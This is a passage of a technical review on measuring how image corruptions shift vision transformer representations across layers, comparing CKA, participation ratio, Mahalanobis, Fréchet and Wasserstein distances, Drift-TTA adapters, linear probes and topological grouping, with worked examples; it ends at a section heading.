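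CKA does not change when one set of vectors is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Kornblith and colleagues argued for most of these invariances because the orientation of a network's internal coordinates is largely an accident of training. That reasoning doesn't apply when one fixed model receives clean and blurred images, because the coordinates and the classification head are the same for both. A shift common to all images could move them all across a decision boundary while CKA stayed at 1. CKA fits better when the model has changed between measurements.

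Corresponding rows of $X$ and $Y$ must also refer to the same image. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), which studies networks that estimate a pulse from video, nevertheless used CKA to compare a model's behaviour on two different datasets, and warned that the mismatch might dilute the signal. Exchanging two points halved CKA even though the collection of vectors stayed the same. When the datasets are unrelated, the order of the rows is arbitrary, which makes part of the score arbitrary too. An alternative is to compute CKA between pairs of layers on each dataset separately and compare the two resulting maps, which requires no matching of images between datasets.

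### Measures that need only a reference set

The participation ratio estimates over how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions of the set, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The four points have a variance of 0.5 in each direction, so their participation ratio is 2. It stays at 2 after the addition and the exchange, because neither changes the shape of the set. A corruption that halved the second coordinate of every vector would lower it to 1.47, and one that flattened the points onto a line would lower it to 1. An operator can compute the participation ratio for a window of new images and compare it with the value for the reference set. The two samples should be the same size, because the participation ratio of 50 images cannot exceed 49.

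The Mahalanobis distance measures how far one new vector lies from the centre of the reference set, in units of the reference set's spread in that direction. With reference mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Each clean point lies at a distance of 1.41. The addition raises the four distances to 5.66, 4.47, 2.83 and 4.47. The exchange leaves them all at 1.41, because the two images it moves land on points already in the reference set.

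Dividing by the spread makes this measure sensitive to movement in directions where clean images hardly vary. If the reference set has a standard deviation of 0.7 horizontally and 0.07 vertically, a displacement of 0.3 counts as about 0.4 in the first direction and about 4 in the second. Linear CKA instead gives more weight to high-variance directions, which dominate its dot products. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance directions that matter for accuracy can have little effect on CKA.

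Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many images. With 500 reference images and 768 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, generally places every reference image at exactly the same distance from the mean. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related limit: a similarity index that ignores all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish full-rank representations when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are images. A Mahalanobis detector therefore needs many more reference images than dimensions, or a simplified covariance, and its normal range should come from clean images not used to estimate $\Sigma$.

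For two whole sets, $A$ and $B$, the squared Fréchet distance, computed from their means and covariances, is

$$F^2 = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B - 2(\Sigma_A \Sigma_B)^{1/2}\right).$$

The addition gives $F^2 = 9$, all of it from the means. The Wasserstein distance makes no such reduction. For two sets of $n$ vectors, it finds the cheapest way to move one set onto the other:

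$$W = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \|a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. The mean paired distance is the cost of one particular pairing, the true one, so for the same images $W$ can never exceed it. Nor can $W$ be smaller than the distance between the two means. After the exchange, the mean paired distance is 0.71, but both set distances are zero, as any distance between the two collections must be.

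The two set distances differ when we rotate the four points by 45 degrees. The mean and covariance stay the same, so the Fréchet distance is zero, but every point has moved and $W$ is 0.77.

Neither calculation needs clean copies of the new images. In deployment, however, the new window of images contains different scenes from the reference set, and two finite samples of clean images will be some distance apart even when no shift has occurred. The same is true of maximum mean discrepancy, so a test for shift has to allow for this baseline distance.

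### The path of one image through the layers

Two further features describe a single image's trajectory. Sabour and colleagues start from the average patch vector at each layer, $h_0$ to $h_L$, where $h_0$ is the input embedding, and define

$$\mathrm{Mag} = \frac{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_L-h_0\|}, \qquad \mathrm{Ang} = \frac{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\angle(h_{l+1},h_l)}{\angle(h_L,h_0)}.$$

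The magnitude feature is the ratio of step length to start-to-end distance mentioned earlier, and the angle feature is its counterpart for angles. Both can be computed without a clean copy.

Suppose the four points are the representations of one image at four successive positions. Each of the three steps is 1.41 long, and the distance from the first point, (1, 0), to the last, (0, −1), is also 1.41, so the magnitude feature is 1. Each step turns the vector by 90 degrees, and the first and last vectors are also 90 degrees apart, so the angle feature is also 1. Three steps along a straight line would give a magnitude feature of 1/3, the minimum for three steps. The minimum for a network with 12 blocks is 1/12, so raw values from networks of different depth are not comparable.

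The magnitude feature does not change when a corruption adds the same vector at every layer. In a residual network, this happens when a disturbance enters with the pixels and no block's output changes in response. The paired distance is then the same at every layer, and the steps between layers match those of the clean image. The magnitude feature therefore detects a corruption only through the blocks' response to it. Layers with long steps also count for more in the average, a problem the angle feature avoids because it does not depend on length. Finally, the ratio becomes unstable if a path ends near its start.

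### Choosing a measure

The table shows the values of the measures for sets and pairs under each of the three changes. For these points, relative drift equals the mean paired distance because every clean vector has length 1.

| Measure | Needs clean copies | Clean value | Add (3, 0) to all | Exchange two | Rotate all by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired distance | yes | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
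| Mean cosine distance | yes | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Linear CKA | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean Mahalanobis distance | no | 1.41 | 4.36 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Fréchet distance, squared | no | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | no | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |

The measures disagree because they capture different things, not because any of them is wrong. Paired distance measures how far each image's vector moved. CKA shows whether the images kept their arrangement relative to one another, Mahalanobis distance shows whether an image now lies somewhere unusual, and the set distances show whether the collection as a whole changed. If a corruption makes the network represent a dog where it normally represents wolves, and a wolf where it normally represents dogs, the paired measures and CKA will register the change. Detectors that compare this layer's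 vectors with a reference set will miss it because every vector is ordinary. A larger reference set would not remove this limit on detection without clean copies.

Two papers can rank the same two corruptions in opposite orders if one reports drift as one minus CKA and the other reports relative drift. One minus CKA is also not a proper distance. Davari and colleagues note from earlier work that CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the drift from clean images to severity 5 can exceed the sum of the drifts from clean to severity 3 and from severity 3 to severity 5.

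### A few images can dominate CKA

Shifting all images in the same way leaves CKA at 1, but shifting only some of them can lower it. Adding (3, 0) to only the first two of the four points, instead of all four, halves the mean paired distance to 1.5 and lowers CKA from 1 to 0.76. In practice, corruptions are unlikely to shift all images equally. For example, artificial snow should change a photograph of a black cat more than one of a ski slope.

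Davari and colleagues worked out how far CKA can fall. Take a centred set of vectors, leave a fraction $\rho$ of them in place (the subset $S$) and move the rest together in one direction. As the distance moved grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the altered set tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

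CKA ignores shifts common to all images, so moving one image away is equivalent to leaving it in place and moving all the others. The formula gives $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1\cdot\sqrt{2}$, or 0.47, for one of the four points, and 0.001 for one image of typical length among 10,000 with a participation ratio of 100. A single outlier could therefore, in principle, make two otherwise identical sets look unrelated.

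The outlier has to be extreme, however. By a rough calculation from the CKA formula, a single moved image lowers CKA to about 0.7 when the square of its displacement, measured in typical vector lengths, equals the number of images divided by the square root of the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 100, the image must move about 32 typical lengths in a sample of 10,000 images, but only about three in a sample of 100. Outliers are therefore mainly a danger in small samples.

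A large group of points can move a much shorter distance than a small group and still lower centered kernel alignment (CKA). Davari and colleagues took a convolutional network's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and moved one whole class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA quickly fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also trained a network to produce CKA maps they had chosen, including one shaped like a Christmas tree, and accuracy barely changed from 85.9%. A vision transformer gave similar results.

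This evidence shows that CKA does not always track a model's behaviour, but training a network to distort its own CKA is very different from an ordinary distribution shift, such as one caused by a dirty camera lens. Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) gives a milder example. It applied the Laplacian, an edge-detecting filter, to an input image and relabelled the filter's discrete output values without losing information. CKA still indicated a mismatch, while mutual information correctly indicated none.

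A high CKA score does not guarantee that a representation has kept the information needed for the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare 16 frozen encoders on corrupted satellite and aerial images. Representations from encoders trained on satellite and aerial data changed less under corruption than those from encoders trained on ImageNet, but they lost just as much task information.

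### Small samples inflate CKA

Standard CKA also overstates similarity when there are few images and many dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples by 1,024 features with unrelated random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. CKA rose towards 1 as the number of features grew, even though the true similarity was always zero.

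They cite an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random data. When both sets have $P$ features and $n$ samples, it simplifies to

$$\frac{P}{P+n+1}.$$

For the 768-number vectors of ViT-Base, this gives 0.88 with 100 images, 0.43 with 1,000, 0.07 with 10,000 and 0.015 with 50,000. A corruption that completely destroyed the original arrangement could therefore still give a CKA of 0.43 in a study with 1,000 images. Real features are correlated, which lowers this floor. For normally distributed vectors, the participation ratio roughly takes the place of $P$, so with 1,000 images and a participation ratio of 50 the floor is about 0.05. The participation ratio can differ between layers, and the floor changes with it, so in a small sample a CKA curve over depth may rise or fall for this reason alone.

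The cause is the diagonal of the table of dot products. Every image resembles itself in both conditions, and those cells count as agreement. In the four-point exchange, the whole score of 0.5 came from the diagonal. The correction that Murphy and colleagues recommend, which Kornblith and colleagues had already adopted in a later version of their paper, sets the diagonal to zero and centres the remaining entries $a_{ij}$ of each table as follows:

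$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{ik} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,m} a_{km}, \qquad i \neq j.$$

Corrected CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and is −0.5 for the exchange. Across all 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four images, standard CKA averages 0.67 and never drops below 0.5. Corrected CKA averages exactly zero, as it should for a random assignment.

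Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one set of representations and computing CKA again as a control, which takes almost no extra compute. When they compared convolutional networks with brain recordings, standard CKA was nearly as high for shuffled data as for correctly matched data. In a drift study, a CKA score indicates real similarity only if it exceeds the shuffled score.

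The number of images needed depends on the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between pairs of models on ImageNet subsets of 1 to 40 images per class. Most versions gave stable values by 10 images per class, or 10,000 images in total, but one with a narrow kernel, which emphasises close neighbours, needed more. The narrow kernel also has an advantage, since Davari and colleagues found that a similar one was unaffected when they moved one cluster of artificial points away from another.

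### High-norm tokens in large transformers

In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens can have far larger norms than the rest, which complicates measuring drift by the distance between representations. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied these tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), mainly in DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers had roughly ten times the norm of ordinary tokens and separated from them at around layer 15 of 40.

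The outliers appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically in plain background. They held less local information than other tokens. A linear model could recover a patch's position from 22.8% of them, against 41.7% of ordinary tokens. But they held more information about the whole image. A classifier that identified the model of a car from one randomly chosen patch token was 85.2% accurate with outliers and 10.8% accurate with ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information.

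A few outlier tokens can dominate the distance between representations. A 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches has 256 patch tokens, of which about six would be outliers. If ordinary tokens have length 1 and outliers length 10, those six account for about 70% of the total squared length. Now suppose a corruption changes every token by 0.5 and also moves one outlier from one patch of sky to another. Those two patches each change by about 10 and contribute about three-quarters of the total squared distance. A token-by-token drift score would then mostly reflect a change in which patches the network uses for storage.

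Outliers can still dominate the drift score if the patches are averaged first. If they point in similar directions, moving one to a different patch has little effect on the average, but adding one would shift it by 10/256, or 0.04. By comparison, changes of 0.5 in random directions across all 256 tokens would mostly cancel, shifting the average by only about 0.03. Corruption could plausibly alter the number of outliers, because blur makes neighbouring patches more alike and noise makes them less alike. That would be a real response to the corruption, but a drift score dominated by it would reflect little of the change in the other 250 patches.

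Not every model has these outlier tokens, so it helps to plot token lengths before choosing a measure. Darcet and colleagues found them in only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes, but also in base-size models trained with labels or captions. The choice of cut-off also matters. Darcet and colleagues picked a length of 150 by eye for one model, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-examines their claims on other architectures, describes outliers as the top 2% of tokens by length. A fixed percentage marks some tokens as outliers in every image, so it can't show whether a corruption creates or removes them.

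Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can serve as storage. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This doesn't help someone monitoring a model already in use. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the outliers and editing their activations, but the edited network is not quite the one whose drift the operator wanted to measure. A simpler option is to rescale each patch token to length 1 before comparing or averaging, which leaves the network unchanged. No token can then outweigh the others, but the measurement misses any corruption that changes only the tokens' lengths.

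## How corruption changes representations from layer to layer

Stronger corruption moves a vision transformer's internal vectors further, and the corruptions that move them furthest tend to cause the most errors. Sabour and colleagues measured both effects in ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches, with frozen weights. They passed each corrupted image and its clean copy through the network and computed the paired relative drift between their patch averages at the input embedding and the output of each of the 12 blocks. They used 10,000 image pairs per condition on CIFAR-100-C and 50,000 on ImageNet-C.

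### Drift and error across 75 conditions

For each of the 75 conditions, Sabour and colleagues compared the average drift with the share of images the network misclassified. Pearson correlation measures how closely the 75 points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order.

| Drift against error | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all 75 conditions | 0.73 | 0.78 |
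| Spearman, all 75 conditions | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pearson within a single severity | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Pearson after removing severity averages | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval for the value above | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| Spearman, controlling for severity | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The first two rows overstate the link between drift and error, because both rise with severity. Suppose every corruption had a drift of about 0.1 and an error of about 20% at severity 1, and a drift of about 0.5 and an error of about 60% at severity 5. The overall correlation would be close to 1, even if drift did not predict which of two corruptions at the same severity caused more errors. Sabour and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the average drift and average error at each severity. A corruption then supports the link only if its drift and error are both above or both below the average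 for its severity.

Correlations of 0.73 and 0.78 between drift and error mean that a linear fit on drift accounts for 53% and 61% of the variance in error, respectively. The relationship is weaker but remains after controlling for severity, with drift accounting for 40% of the remaining variance on CIFAR-100-C and 28% on ImageNet-C.

The intervals are wide because the 75 conditions are not independent. Fog at severity 4, for example, is much like fog at severity 3. Sabour and colleagues therefore resampled whole corruptions, keeping the five severities of each together, which leaves effectively 15 units. They also randomly shuffled complete five-severity drift profiles among the corruptions, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain. At the lower end of the ImageNet-C interval,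 drift would account for only about 4% of the remaining variance.

Each point in this analysis is a condition, averaged over thousands of images, so the correlations do not show that drift predicts errors on single images. If three conditions had average drifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and error rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, the correlation across conditions would be perfect. Within each condition, however, the misclassified images could easily have moved less than the correctly classified ones. The representation of a clear photograph of a dog may move a long way and still be classified as a dog, while that of an ambiguous photograph needs to move only slightly to be classified as a wolf. Anyone who wanted to use drift to find individual errors would have to test how well it predicts correctness within a condition.

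The correlations also do not show that internal vectors are needed to rank the conditions. A corruption that destroys more of the picture usually changes the pixels more, moves the vectors more and causes more errors. A simple measure of pixel change is therefore the natural baseline, and drift would have to rank the conditions better than this baseline to show that the network's vectors add anything.

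### Where in the network drift arises

Sabour and colleagues plotted relative drift at each depth, with one curve per severity. Each curve is an average over all 15 corruptions, which may have very different profiles. Their correlations use drift averaged over all depths, so they do not show which layer's drift follows error most closely.

Such differences are likely, at least when the readout averages the patches. The patch embedding is linear, so averaging the embedded patches gives the same result as embedding the average patch, apart from a position term that is the same for every image. Drift at the input therefore depends only on how a corruption changes the average of the 196 patches.

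A brightness change shifts that average much more than noise of a similar size does. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a brightness change adds 0.2 to each, every number in the average patch rises by 0.2 (ignoring values that hit the upper limit). Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 mostly cancels across patches, and changes each number in the average by only about $0.2/\sqrt{196}$, or 0.014. Blur should also change the average patch very little, since it spreads light between neighbouring pixels without changing the overall brightness.

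Gaussian noise causes less drift at the input than brightness does, but it harms accuracy more. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted ViT-B/16 classified only 42.0% of noisy images correctly, compared with 86.0% of brightened images. Because noise barely changes the patch average at the input, nearly all of the patch-average drift it causes must arise inside the blocks, which respond to the noise in each patch before the patches are averaged. Brightness can cause a large drift at the input with little effect on accuracy. Averaging over all 13 positions mixes these two kinds of drift, which may weaken the average's correlation with error.

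Relative drift can also fall with depth when later blocks remove none of the disturbance, so the fall is easy to mistake for repair. If the disturbance stays the same while the clean vectors grow to four times their length, relative drift falls by three-quarters. Testing whether later blocks remove the disturbance also requires measuring the distance between the clean and corrupted vectors without dividing it by the clean vectors' length.

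### Does reversing the drift restore accuracy?

If drift causes errors, then moving the corrupted vectors back should remove some of them. Sabour and colleagues tried this with Drift-TTA, a form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model to the images it meets in use. They left the original weights alone and attached a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to three linear maps in each block. A map that normally computes $Wx + b$ then computes

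$$Wx + b + \alpha\,AB\,x.$$

$B$ reduces the input to four numbers and $A$ expands them to the size of the output, so each adapter can make only a simple correction. Because $A$ starts at zero, the network initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapters. Each adapter has a gate $\alpha$ that sets the strength of its correction. With three adapters in each of 12 blocks, there are 36 gates.

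Training uses a corrupted image $x$ and a cleaner version $x^{\mathrm{tgt}}$ of the same image. The main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{0}(x^{\mathrm{tgt}})\right\|^2+\left\|o^{\theta}(x)-o^{0}(x^{\mathrm{tgt}})\right\|^2.$$

Here $h_l$ is the patch average after block $l$, and $o$ is the list of class scores. The superscript $\theta$ marks the network with adapters, and 0 marks the original. The first term penalises paired drift at every block with weight 1, and the second penalises any difference in the final output. Two smaller terms discourage large corrections and changes to images that need no correction.

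In one version, $x^{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the clean copy. The other version needs no clean images. It corrupts an already corrupted image further and trains the adapters to move the vectors of the more corrupted image towards those of the less corrupted one. The idea is that a correction that moves a very blurred image towards a blurred one should also move a blurred image part of the way towards a clean one.

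Sabour and colleagues trained the adapters on 14 corruptions at all five severities and tested them on the fifteenth, repeating this for each corruption. In the online variant, they also adjusted the 36 gates for each batch of images. They started the gates at 1 for every batch and changed them to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident. The table gives mean accuracy at severity 5, in percent. The Drift-TTA results include the online step for CIFAR-100-C but not for ImageNet-C.

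| Method | CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6 | 35.8 | 55.5 |
| Drift-TTA with clean targets | 78.2 | 48.8 | 60.7 |
| Drift-TTA with corrupted targets | 74.9 | 47.4 | 60.2 |
| Best competing method | 75.7 | 42.6 | 66.1 |

Correcting drift may not account for all of the large rise from 61.6% to 78.2%, because besides aligning the hidden vectors, Drift-TTA also matches the outputs and, in the online variant, makes the predictions more confident.

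A further experiment suggests that the online confidence step matters least. Sabour and colleagues trained one set of adapters on all 15 corruptions and tested it on the benchmark's four extra ones. With clean training targets, the fixed adapters raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 68.9% to 83.4%, and adding the online step left it at 83.4%. With corrupted targets, the online step raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.6%.

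The output-matching term is harder to rule out as an explanation. Training a network to give corrupted images the same class scores as clean ones should improve accuracy even if the hidden vectors play no special part. By contrast, aligning the patch averages does not guarantee the right answer, because the classification head in a standard ViT takes the class token as input, and those averages exclude it. Sabour and colleagues do not report training adapters with only one of the two terms. Training one set of adapters on each term, with the same images and number of steps, would separate their effects.

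PEA, a competing method, arguably offers better evidence that correcting hidden vectors helps. Sabour and colleagues describe it as adjusting hidden features layer by layer using only feature statistics. It reached 75.7% on CIFAR-100-C and raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 64.5%, a larger gain than Drift-TTA's. But PEA corrects the statistics of a stream of images, so its success is evidence that removing a shift in the whole collection helps, and weaker evidence about the path each image takes through the layers.

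The gains from Drift-TTA also depend on what the adapters have already seen. In the test with four new corruptions, the fixed adapters with clean targets changed accuracy as follows:

| New corruption | CIFAR-100-C, before and after | ImageNet-C, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8 → 80.7 | 64.3 → 71.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6 → 84.4 | 44.9 → 54.9 |
| Spatter | 85.3 → 86.4 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
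| Saturation | 80.7 → 81.8 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble several of the 15 training corruptions, which include three kinds of noise and four of blur. Spatter and saturation have fewer close relatives in the training set, and the adapters hardly helped with them. Those two also lowered accuracy less to begin with, so there was less to recover. Still, the adapters seem to have learned to correct noise and blur rather than to restore the clean representation in general. In one case, impulse noise in CIFAR-100-C, the version with corrupted targets reduced accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%.

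Moving the vectors back did not reliably bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy either. Expected calibration error measures this gap, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. With clean targets and the online step, the error fell from 10.1% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100-C but rose from 11.5% to 13.0% on ImageNet-C.

Sabour and colleagues also derived a limit on how much misalignment can remain when the corruptions met in use differ from those in training. Let $R_{\mathrm{off}}$ be the mean squared misalignment on training images and $R_{\mathrm{te}}$ the same quantity in use. If the training misalignment follows a normal distribution centred on zero with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, their bound can be written as

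$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{te}}}{R_{\mathrm{off}}}\le 1+2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{d}}+\frac{2\kappa}{d},$$

where $\kappa$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the misalignment distribution in use departs from the one in training. If $\kappa$ is 1% of $d$, misalignment can grow by at most 22%. An operator could not check this in practice, since estimating $\kappa$ requires reference versions of the new images. Sabour and colleagues add that the bound guarantees neither a recovered trajectory nor better accuracy.

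### Networks that move less can be more overconfident

Within one network, the corruptions that cause more drift tend to cause more errors, but comparisons between networks suggest a different relationship. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders trained on satellite images with encoders trained on photographs, including both transformers and convolutional networks. They fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's vectors for clean images, then applied it unchanged to images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

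They recorded CKA, cosine similarity and the participation ratio at four evenly spaced depths. Their published comparisons cover only the last depth, just before the classifier, so they don't show how these measures change from layer to layer. At that depth, average CKA between clean and corrupted images fell from 0.93 at severity 1 to 0.71 at severity 5 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.83 to 0.40 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

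The more stable encoders tended to have larger increases in calibration error. In each of the 15 conditions, Lehmann and colleagues ranked 15 encoders by CKA and by how much their calibration error had grown. The rank correlation was positive every time, with a median of 0.39, and was statistically significant in six conditions. Because all 15 comparisons use the same encoders, they provide much weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would.

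Lehmann and colleagues propose that if a representation barely changes under corruption, the classifier never receives the change that would lower its confidence. Their encoders' average accuracy still fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. The proposal would explain how a network can have low drift and high confidence while making many errors.

The choice of measure may explain part of the apparent stability. On clean images, the satellite and aerial encoders had an average participation ratio of about 13, compared with about 31 for the others, so their variance lies in far fewer directions. Because linear CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, a corruption that disturbed many of them could harm classification while leaving CKA high.

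The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training. Lehmann and colleagues point out that training on ordinary photographs often includes random blur and colour changes, while many satellite encoders learn mainly from cropped, flipped and masked images. The representations of the encoders trained on photographs moved more under blur, even though training with blur would be expected to make them move less. Augmentation therefore does not easily explain the CKA gap, though it could still affect calibration. Panopticon, a satellite model built to accept images from any sensor, is an exception to the pattern, with a high CKA of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident errors among displaced images.

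Part of this study concerns single images rather than correlations across 75 conditions. For each condition, Lehmann and colleagues computed the distance between every image and its clean copy and correlated it with prediction confidence. If the classifier responded sensibly to displacement, images that moved further would receive lower confidence and the correlation would be strongly negative. It averaged about −0.07 for the satellite and aerial encoders and −0.17 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are small, so confidence hardly reflected how far an image had moved.

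The method section describes the same calculation for drift and correctness, but the results don't include its value. They do include the share of images with above-median drift for which the classifier assigned a probability above 0.9 to an incorrect class. This share was about 14% for satellite and aerial encoders and about 6% for the others.

Half of all images have above-median drift, so these shares amount to about 28% and 12% of the more displaced half. That is a serious number of errors for anyone who relies on confidence, but it does not show that displaced images are riskier than others, because the corresponding share for the less displaced half is missing. Drift would be very useful for finding confident errors if that share were only 5%, but useless if it were also 28%.

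These results limit the use of one network's drift threshold on another. Low drift within a network may mean that the corruption is mild, but lower drift in one network than in another may mean either that its representations preserve the useful content of the image or that they fail to reflect the damage.

### Which layers keep the class information

Drift measures how much a vector changes, but not whether the image's class can still be recovered from it. A linear probe tests this. Researchers freeze the network, collect the vectors at one layer, and train a linear classifier on them. High accuracy means a flat boundary in that space can still separate the classes.

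Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained such probes on the class token of an 86-million-parameter ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They tested 11 datasets, including CIFAR-10 and five of its corrupted versions at severity 5. As the gap between the pretraining data and the test dataset widened, probes on the last layers did worse, and probes on the middle layers did best. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on the same dataset, the last layer gave the best results.

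Odonnat and colleagues infer that the last layers specialise in the task they were trained for, while middle layers keep features that remain useful for other images. They dispute an earlier explanation by Skean and colleagues, who found that middle layers had an advantage only in a vision model trained to predict images piece by piece, and attributed the advantage to that kind of training. Skean and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which was already in their models' pretraining data, so the test involved too little shift to reveal a weakness in the last layers that appears under shift.

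The probes also worked better at some points inside a block than at others. The feedforward network expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, passes these through a nonlinear activation function, and compresses them back to 768 to form the block's update. The table shows probe accuracy in percent at three of these points, at the best layer for each.

| Images | After the activation | Compressed update | Block output |
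|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
| Contrast | 80.20 | 70.85 | 77.95 |
| Motion blur | 71.15 | 60.90 | 67.75 |
| Snow | 69.30 | 61.50 | 67.70 |
| Speckle noise | 63.35 | 58.00 | 59.80 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.85 | 56.70 | 58.20 |

On all five corruptions, the expanded vectors after the activation gave the best results, though on clean CIFAR-10 they were the worst of the three. Their greater width (3,072 dimensions rather than 768) cannot alone explain the advantage under corruption, because the vectors just before the activation are equally wide, and probes on them reached only 58.75% under Gaussian noise and 66.80% under motion blur.

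Choosing a better layer or module recovers only a small part of the performance lost to corruption. Under Gaussian noise, the best probe scored 3.65 points higher than one on the block output but still about 30 points below the clean result. Some of that gap may come from smaller training sets, because Odonnat and colleagues had to split each corrupted collection, using 80% to train the probe and 20% to test it.

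The collections were ranked by how accurately the fine-tuned network classified them, with lower accuracy taken to mean a larger shift. This ranking needs some caution, since a collection may be hard to classify simply because its images contain little information. Comparing CIFAR-10 with its own corrupted versions is safer because the classes and scenes stay the same.

The more important limit is that every probe was trained on labelled images with the same corruption it was tested on. If fog shifts every image's vector equally, a probe trained on foggy images will separate the classes as well as before, but a classifier trained on clear images may put every foggy image in one class. Good probe accuracy in the middle layers therefore shows that class information is present there, but the network's own classification head, which was trained on other images, may be unable to use it.

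Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because the fine-tuned networks in this study were trained on the corrupted collection. A deployed classifier has usually been trained on clean images and is given corrupted ones later. Neither the depth profile of the purely pretrained network nor that of the network adapted to the corruption describes this case.

### Groups of images at different depths

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) examine how images group together at each layer of a classifier. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 96.0% accuracy and collected its vectors for 200 test images, 20 from each class. The method connects any two images whose cosine distance is below a threshold, then gradually raises the threshold. The images start out separate, then form groups that merge until all 200 are in one group. A layer separates the classes well if each class forms its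 own group and the groups stay apart over a wide range of thresholds.

On clean images, the classes at encoder layer 9 merged quickly into a single group, while those at layer 11 remained distinct for much longer. This agrees with the probes on fine-tuned networks, which worked best at the end of the network, although the two methods have little in common. Probes fit a boundary between the classes, while this method detects gaps between them.

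Athreya and Rosen score the groups in two ways to distinguish classes that split from classes that merge. Purity is the share of images whose class is the most common one in their group. Homogeneity, as they define it, is the share of images that belong to the largest single piece of their class. For example, if 20 dogs and 20 wolves start in two groups, one for each class, both scores are 1. If each class then splits into two groups of ten, homogeneity falls to 0.5 while purity stays at 1. If the two original groups merge instead, purity falls to 0.5 while homogeneity stays at 1.

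A paired drift score could be the same whether corruption splits a class or merges two, but the effects on classification would differ. If dogs split into two groups, a classifier may still easily tell them from wolves, especially if it is retrained. Retraining won't help much once dogs and wolves occupy the same region. Athreya and Rosen combine the scores with weights of 0.7 for purity and 0.3 for homogeneity, so in this example splitting the classes gives 0.85 and merging them gives 0.65.

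However, the grouping rule can exaggerate a merger, because a chain of a few intermediate images is enough to join two large groups even if a classifier could still separate nearly all of their members. The scores also require correct labels, so they are useful for studying a network in the laboratory but not for monitoring it in use.

### Why the depth profiles disagree

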